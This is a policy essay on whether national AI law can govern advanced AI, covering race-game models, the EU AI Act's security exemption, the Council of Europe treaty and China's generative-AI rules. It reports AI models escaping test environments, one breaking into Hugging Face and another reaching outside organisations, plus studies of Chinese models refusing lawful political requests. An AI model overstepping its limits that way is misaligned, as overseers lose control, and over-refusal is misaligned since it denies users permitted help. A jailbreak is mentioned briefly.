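# Can legislation alone govern advanced AI if governments may use it to gain power?

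## The two objections to relying on national law

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence by passing laws, as they do for medicines and aircraft. The European Union has an AI Act, China has strict rules on training data and foreign AI systems, and members of the US Congress have proposed bills. Much of this activity concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of it concerns superintelligence, meaning future AI that would exceed human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. The dangers range from criminals using a model to build cyberweapons to developers losing control of a system altogether.

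Critics make two objections to meeting these dangers by legislation alone, meaning statutes passed by national or regional lawmakers without treaties, outside verification or independent checks on the government. The reach objection is that a national law cannot solve the problem because AI development can continue in, or move to, places where the law does not apply. The abuse objection is that a government with power over AI may use that power for its own ends. A person can hold either objection without the other. For example, they may trust their own government completely but worry about a laboratory in a rival state, or they may not want the police to control the best models even though they fear no foreign rival.

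### The legal instruments

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds everyone within its scope, and courts can enforce it. An executive order is an instruction to government agencies from the head of the executive, who in the United States is the president. It needs no vote, and the next president can withdraw it. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company, usually with no legal penalty for breaking it. An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to supply goods or services to certain foreign users. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds only those that join.

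All of these except the treaty figured in one American dispute in June 2026. Congress had passed no statute on the large models that underlie AI products, although Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) noted in March that the companies kept national security officials informed in a kind of "off the books" regulation. The policy writer Dean Ball describes the dispute in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary programme to test frontier models before release, in a section that expressly authorised no mandatory licence. The AI company Anthropic then released a model called Fable. Officials learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and demanded that the company withdraw the model. When Anthropic did not, the government placed export controls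 on it for everyone who was not a US person. Zakaria, in *AI is too important to govern by grudge*, cites reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it had to switch the model off for everyone, including Americans.

### The reach objection

Vinge made this objection before any AI law existed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that the economic and military advantage of each advance in automation was so great that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His version is stronger than most later ones because he thought progress would continue even if every government feared it. If so, a treaty would work no better than a national law.

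The best-known modern version of the objection comes from *The AI power paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. They contrast AI with climate change. Every country's cut in emissions helps a little, whereas one dangerous model released from one lax country could do damage everywhere. They conclude that global governance is "only as good as the worst-governed country, company, or technology". Their evidence is mostly about the copying of finished models, such as Meta's Llama-1, which leaked onto the internet within days of its release. They concede that the most powerful models still need sophisticated hardware. Few places can train the largest models, so the objection is weaker against a law on training them than against a law on who may possess a finished one.

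Fear that AI work will move elsewhere also keeps governments from passing laws. Chesterman, in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, observes that no major jurisdiction has banned research into general AI, either because the threat does not seem immediate or because a ban might push the work elsewhere. The tragedy of his title is that those with more leverage to regulate AI have less interest in doing so.

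A numerical example shows how the trap works. States A and B each choose to restrain AI development or to race. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A's legislature passes a strict law and B's does not. B can match A's restraint and get 3, or race and get 4, so it races. A's law leaves A with 1, which is worse than the 2 it would have had without the law. Both states prefer 3 each to 2 each, but neither can secure that outcome by legislating at home. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

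Suppose the two states agree to restrain, with inspectors who detect cheating with probability p and a penalty F for a state that is caught. Cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement then yields 4 − pF on average, compared with 3 for complying, so cheating is the worse choice when pF is greater than 1. The penalty must exceed 2 if the chance of detection is one half, and 10 if it is one in ten. The threshold is the same when the partner is racing, because cheating then yields 2 − pF and complying yields 1.

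The penalty F is hard to make large enough because A's parliament cannot fine B. If A can only punish B by racing again, B drops from 3 to 2, a loss of one point per round. One round of retaliation can therefore never bring pF above 1, and with a one-in-four chance of detection, A would have to keep it up for more than four rounds. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman doubt that penalties could ever be large enough, arguing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake.

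### When racing harms the racer

Katzke and Futerman nonetheless think an agreement is feasible, because they reject the payoffs in the table. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence might provoke a pre-emptive attack from a nuclear-armed rival, lose control of the system, or see its own political order overturned, so winning the race may be worth little. In their illustration, two restrained states get 10 each and two racing states get 1 each, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. A still does better to race if B races, but now does better to restrain if B restrains. This is a trust dilemma, which calls for assurance about the other side's conduct more than punishment.

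The payoffs determine how sure A must be that B will show restraint. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will. Restraint brings A an average of 10q, and racing brings 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is the better choice once q exceeds one ninth, about 11 per cent, so even rather poor verification (the methods by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement) would be enough. The threshold is this low because of the wide gap between the payoffs of 10 and 1. If only the lone racer's payoff in the first table is changed, from 4 to 2.5, A needs to be more than two-thirds sure of B.

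Whether a law needs enforcement or only assurance thus depends on how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with the prize for building a safe one first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this comparison formally. It assumes that a state that races and wins faces a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and it measures the harm of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and low technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both states race if this multiple is below about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other does not. Between these thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. When one state has a clear lead, the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to catch up.

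The inputs, including the 15 per cent, are guesses, and governments act on their own perception of the risk. The evidence on how they perceive it is mixed. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that Washington and Beijing both saw AI as a zero-sum contest, which is close to the first table. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

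### Competition between regulators

States also have options between restraint and racing. They can write rules of varying strictness, and companies respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this as a game in *AI regulation* (2025). Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator can step up enforcement, for instance by applying the law to conduct abroad that has effects at home, or tolerate the evasion. Companies can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China when they would not accept its censorship laws. A country can therefore end up with no regulation, with compliance, with partial evasion or with no product.

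In the model with many countries, one possible result is that a single large market sets the rule for everyone. This "Brussels effect" partly answers the objection that national law has limited reach. Apple, for example, moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. But the effect lasts only while companies want to sell in that market, and Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe. A laboratory that sells nothing there has no such reason to comply, and neither does a military laboratory anywhere. The other possible results in the model are a tolerable patchwork of local regimes, harmonised rules, and a split into separate national AI systems.

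Lancieri and colleagues expect something between the patchwork and the splintering, in which states insist on their own rules for strategic matters such as computing infrastructure and cooperate selectively on the rest. They suggest that the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the Biden administration's safety measures, may encourage companies to move to a more permissive country. They also warn of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, and say that technology firms captured the Irish privacy regulator. Capture is also a failure of government, but the abuse objection is about a state that uses its power over companies and everyone else for its own benefit.

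### The abuse objection

Most of these models treat a state as one player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, because a ruling party also tries to keep executive power, and its short-term decisions may contradict what is rational for the country. The people who write and enforce an AI law belong to a government that wants AI. Bremmer and Suleyman expect every government with the resources to compete for AI supremacy, whether for economic and military advantage or for help in repression. In a 2026 essay on policy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the balance of power between state and society separately from regulation and public safety among the areas that need rethinking.

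A government can turn AI law to its advantage in three ways. One is to exempt itself. A national-security exemption removes military, defence or intelligence uses from a law's scope, so a ban on facial recognition in public could bind a supermarket chain but not an intelligence agency. There is a good reason for such exemptions, since publishing a military system's test results would help an enemy. But this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to see how broadly the government applies the exemption.

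A government can also use vague terms against its opponents. Where a law forbids "harmful" output or "unacceptable" risk without saying how to measure either, officials decide case by case and can be lenient with friends and strict with critics. Ball contrasts this with the US Food and Drug Administration. Its statute lists the grounds on which it may refuse a drug, it must explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal, ultimately to the courts. Nothing comparable was visible in the Fable dispute. Ball found no text to analyse, and he thinks officials judged a technical question hastily and with prejudice against a company already fighting the Pentagon. Two other policy analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies hold back new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning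 of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. None of this proves bad faith, since there was a jailbreak, its severity is unclear, and Ball blames both sides. But if officials had acted in bad faith, outsiders would have had very little evidence to show it.

Finally, a government can take the capability for its own use. Requiring developers to submit models for testing gives officials early access to them, and the power to refuse licences gives officials something to bargain with. Katzke and Futerman consider the extreme case, in which superintelligence gives a state a decisive advantage over foreign armies. The few people who controlled it would then have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and a successful coup would become far more likely. This argument depends on the assumption of a decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman take from those who want to race in order to show where it leads.

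Critics of regulation take such dangers as a reason for less of it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator partly because so many special interests would try to sway it. One reader replied to *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that advocates of regulation know how often it misfires but think a world without it would be even worse off. Ball draws a different lesson from the Fable dispute, which took place without any federal statute on frontier models. He wants Congress to pass a law that constrains both industry and government. If he is right, the absence of such a law does not protect against abuse, because officials will use whatever older powers they have.

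### How the objections conflict

Answering the reach objection takes more government action, at the international level, because if laws stop at the border, states must agree on common rules and let someone check on them. This conflicts with the abuse objection, which is that giving governments more power is dangerous, since a treaty also gives them more power. Bremmer and Suleyman's remedy shows the conflict. They propose an international board with the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model or direct national authorities to do so, and they accept that "some level of online censorship will be necessary". States would keep a final veto over policy, which may reassure a reader who fears a world authority but not one who fears the state holding the veto.

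Writing at Econlib in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan said that people who call on countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". He gave a 5 per cent probability to a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more, though he admitted to a good deal of guesswork. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people can leave a badly governed country but would have nowhere to go under a world government. Both arguments are about world government, which is much broader than an AI treaty. Chesterman's proposed agency, which he models on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would deal with one technology and offer states a share of its benefits in return for a promise not to weaponise it.

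The two objections reinforce each other in one respect. Suppose state A passes a strict AI law but exempts its own military. A's companies restrain themselves, but its rival B sees a military programme that the law does not cover, and has good reason to treat A as racing. B's best reply is then to race, both on the payoffs in the table and, if B is sure of what it sees, on Katzke and Futerman's. A's citizens live with an unchecked military system, and the law has not led B to show restraint.

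## The EU AI Act and its exemption for national security

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the AI Act, is the first comprehensive statute on AI. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and leaves most other uses unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Few of the companies that build the strongest models are European, so the Act is a good test of whether a regional law can change conduct abroad.

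### Which foreign companies the Act covers

The Act applies to any company that supplies an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also applies to a foreign company whose system produces output for use in the EU. For example, a Texan firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Lyon must follow the rules even if its servers are in Texas. A foreign company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must appoint a representative there to deal with regulators.

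All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), a limit known as a compute threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while one with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵. A company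 can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### Which duties apply now

Lawmakers staggered the start dates of the Act's rules and later changed some of them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law postponed the high-risk rules by 12 or 16 months and added new bans. It also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Most of the current dates are in the Commission's *AI Act* and in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

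| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places |
| August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on labelling AI-generated content |
| December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
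| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including many that police and welfare agencies use |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The delay matters for the objection that governments may abuse AI, because many high-risk uses are by governments. The requirement that public bodies assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

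### Enforcement and what companies have changed

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also take a model off the European market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which is independent of the AI Office and may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

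The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer for model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that by then the office expected companies to have their documentation ready and a representative in place. The office also expected them to have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, or found another way to meet its terms. Most of the large American developers had signed in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

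Foreign companies have changed some of their practices. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. One of them, OpenAI, adds provenance data and invisible watermarks to its models' output, now including audio. OpenAI began labelling images before the rules applied, so the change is only partly due to the Act.

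Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI also notified the EU under the Act after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. All these changes concern labels, documents and reporting. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether the Act has altered how any foreign laboratory trains or tests its models.

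An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations during tests last summer. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the Act may not apply, because it exempts research, including tests on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents, while people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the period when developers know least about a new model. A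 laboratory could also stay outside the Act indefinitely by using its best model only internally.

Where the Act does apply, the AI Office has limited means of checking what companies tell it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers warn EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, are further behind. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, a step due in August 2025.

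None of this shows that strict rules drive developers away. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that companies that find safety audits too burdensome may move to countries with fewer restrictions, but it names no AI developer that has done so.

### Military and national-security uses

The Act binds public authorities as well as companies. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service.

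The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same system to an army and a police force, the system must meet the Act's requirements, although the army's use of it remains exempt. A system built for soldiers also comes under the Act once a police force uses it against ordinary crime.

### Live facial recognition by the police

The Act treats policing separately from national security. It bans the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, meaning the matching of faces or other bodily features against a database as people pass by. Article 5 allows three exceptions:

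- searching for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law allowing them, and that law can be stricter than the Act. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

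These rules partly address the abuse objection because they let someone outside the police refuse permission. But they cover only live identification. When officers search recorded footage, they fall under the looser rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers postponed to December 2027.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires states to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets them choose how to deal with private companies (Council of Europe, 2024).

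The security clause in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is broader than the AI Act's in one way and narrower in another. A state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This may include a system that also serves other purposes, since the clause lacks the word "exclusively", which appears in the Act's exemption. However, the activities must comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. These conditions don't apply to national defence, which is outside the treaty's scope.

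Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's security clause a "blanket exemption". In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, the analyst Nick Reiners points out that the clause would exempt Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. Outside enforcement of the convention is also weak, because each country appoints its own oversight body, governments settle disputes by negotiation, and any party can leave with about three months' notice.

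The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China or Russia. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. Even if all four came this month, the waiting period would delay the convention's entry into force until 1 April 2027. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so ratification gives companies in Europe few new duties.

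### The case for the exemptions and the critics' reply

The governments' main argument is that the EU has no authority over their security services. The EU treaties leave national security as the "sole responsibility of each Member State", and the Commission repeats this in a proposal on the convention, published by EU Monitor. The EU passed the AI Act under its powers over the single market and data protection, which are an odd basis for rules on armed forces and intelligence services. *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that defence has its own EU policy and is subject to public international law.

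Critics reply that security services can work without being exempt from the rules. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) argued this during the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It noted that the European Convention on Human Rights already lets states restrict rights for national security, provided that the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Some governments answer that a blanket exemption does no harm because the convention applies anyway. ECNL responds that countries outside the Council of Europe may join the AI treaty, and the convention does not bind them.

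ECNL argues persuasively about what the rules should be, but its argument does not establish who has the authority to write them. The EU treaties explain well why the Act leaves out intelligence services, but they do not justify a member state having no equivalent law of its own.

The exemption is also hard to apply. A bomb plot, for example, is both a crime for the police and a threat to national security. According to Verfassungsblog, the line between national and public security has blurred in both definitions and institutions. Judges have already had to draw that line in other areas of law. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a state orders telecoms companies to hand data to its intelligence agencies. Such rulings narrow the security exclusions in EU data protection law, and future rulings may also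 narrow the Act's exemption.

### One surveillance system, three buyers

Suppose a shop, a police force and an intelligence service in the same EU country each buy the same camera system, which compares passing faces with a watchlist.

Suppose a shop wants to use cameras to identify known shoplifters. The Act's ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, and the high-risk rules for such cameras do not begin until December 2027. The main obstacle is the EU's general data protection law, which forbids using biometric data to identify people except on narrow grounds such as explicit consent. In 2021, Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a system of this kind. If the cameras also read customers' emotions to choose advertisements, the shop must put up a notice. The Act bans using them to read the emotions of staff at work.

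Under the EU AI Act, the police could not use live facial recognition in a public street to find people on a shop's shoplifting watchlist, because shoplifting is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. They could use it to search for a kidnapped child or a murder suspect if national law allows it and a court or independent authority agrees.

The intelligence service needs no authorisation under the Act, provided it uses the cameras only for national security. It must still obey the European Convention on Human Rights and its country's constitution and intelligence laws, which vary a good deal. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to private life, partly because no independent body had authorised it. The ruling shows that judges can restrain a security service, but it came roughly eight years after the first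 complaint, and the complainants relied on documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

A security service that runs cameras for national security might also recognise a wanted thief on them and pass the name to the police. The cameras would then no longer serve national security exclusively, and the Act's limits on police use should apply. A defendant could raise this in court only after finding out where the name came from. The government that runs the service decides what to keep secret.

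## China's rules for generative AI: safety duties and political control

The main worry about the EU's AI Act is what it leaves security services free to do. China's rules for generative AI raise a different worry, because the state openly uses them to control the political content that AI models produce. The same rules also protect privacy, copyright and children.

### The 2023 Measures

China's basic rules for generative AI are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies issued the Measures, so they are administrative rules rather than a law passed by a legislature. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

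Article 4 begins with a duty to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and the rule of law. The same clause forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms "the nation's image", promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false. The remaining clauses resemble European rules, requiring providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, avoid endangering people's health, and make their services more transparent and accurate.

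A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If it finds users doing something illegal, it must warn or suspend them, keep the records and report the activity. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm. Regulators can suspend the service for a serious violation.

The stricter first draft, from April 2023, required a government safety review of every model and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final version exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking the Measures, much as a laboratory can under the EU's Act.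 The police and the army can also use models internally. The Measures also do not limit the size of a model, although American export controls on chips do so indirectly.

The Measures let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked. China had already begun blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Blocking keeps a foreign product away from most Chinese users, but it does not affect what the foreign laboratory builds.

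### Filing before release

Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", those that could sway opinion or help people organise. Before release, their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the office of a Communist Party commission. In practice, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a chatbot's provider must file the algorithm with the central CAC and separately file the generative service through the provincial office. Pan and Xu describe filing as government approval, though the word suggests only notification.

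The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, Cui (2025) reports. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on models already filed. Each product must display its model's name and a filing number.

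These numbers suggest that the procedure has not stopped companies from launching products. They don't show how many applications the CAC rejected or what companies changed to win approval. The Measures set no deadline for a decision, require no written reasons and provide no appeal. Companies can in principle sue an agency under China's general administrative law, but the Communist Party leads both the courts and the regulator.

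### How the standard tests a model's answers

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, explains how to test a service and supports the filing process. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced an earlier technical document. According to SESEC, a European standards project in China, that document had set the criteria for the Article 17 assessment since 2024. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the new standard.

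The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy;
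- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

A company must first sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the first four groups of risks. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group, and update it every week.

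The company then builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions likely to draw out bad answers. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This test is fairly loose. A bank of the minimum size needs only 400 questions on the eight risks in the first group. If the sample matched the bank, a model could fail half the first-group questions it was asked and still pass, provided it made no other mistakes.

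A separate test of refusals is stricter. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, including at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 500 that it must answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those drawn from the first set and no more than 5 per cent of those drawn from the second.

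The questions a model must answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. The model must also avoid subversion and harm to the national image, which in practice favours answers close to the official view.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or a developer losing control of a model, though a tester might count some weapons advice as promoting terrorism. The standard covers speech in much more detail than the catastrophic dangers that worry many supporters of AI legislation. It is uncertain how strictly officials apply it. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

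### Labelling and other changes since 2025

Since 1 September 2025, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have required providers to add two labels to AI-generated content: one that users can see or hear, and one in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. Social media platforms must check the metadata and put a notice on anything that is, or seems to be, AI-generated. A provider may give a user content without the visible label, but it must keep a log for at least six months. Companies including DeepSeek and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, have introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025).

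Labels help people recognise a fake video, and the EU now requires them too. They can also help officials find out where content came from. In Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan says the labels are meant to curb false and harmful information and to make content easier to trace.

The labelling duties and new rules for particular sectors have made enforcement stricter in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The filing system now also covers new kinds of product. In September and October the CAC registered three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. The standard requires models on phones to have a built-in keyword filter and safety logs that can be uploaded or exported.

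The courts have been developing ordinary liability rules at the same time. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court said that a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider must take.

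### One procedure for safety and censorship

Most of the machinery can serve either purpose.

| Requirement | Use for ordinary safety | Use for political control |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of training data | Removes pornography and private data | Removes banned political material |
| Test questions | Detect discrimination, defamation and leaks of trade secrets | Detect criticism that officials regard as subversive |
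| Required refusals | Stop the model from promoting terrorism | Stop the model from discussing forbidden political subjects |
| Labels and logs | Expose fakes and fraud | Help officials trace the source of unwelcome content |
| Reports on users | Alert the police to crimes | Alert the police to dissidents |

A company goes through all this in one process with one regulator. It cannot get approval for its privacy protections while declining the political test. Since 2025, it has also had to include its labelling plans in its filing.

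The regulator's own reports combine safety and political control. Pan and Xu quote the CAC as saying that companies became more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" during a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025. They also cite the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on earlier audits in which CAC teams focused on how models answered politically sensitive questions.

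### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu tested whether models from China censor more than others. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. The questions came from events censored on social media, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

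Some of the answers the Chinese models did give were badly wrong. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

The gap might have other causes, such as the censorship that has removed material from Chinese training data for decades. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when asked in English, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect. It also came out of academic research, which may explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

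Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more controlled design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. They tested four Chinese and four American models, plus two small models that anyone can download. These are the refusal rates for requests in English:

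| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In one example, the Chinese model Kimi gave instructions for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the city was Chinese. The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, so Chinese law can't be the only cause of the difference.

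The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to help organise people. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise others in support of the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests only to express support. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. The models were less selective, also refusing 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the four models could correctly classify such criticism as not mobilising anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because letting through a forbidden answer is worse for them than refusing a harmless request.

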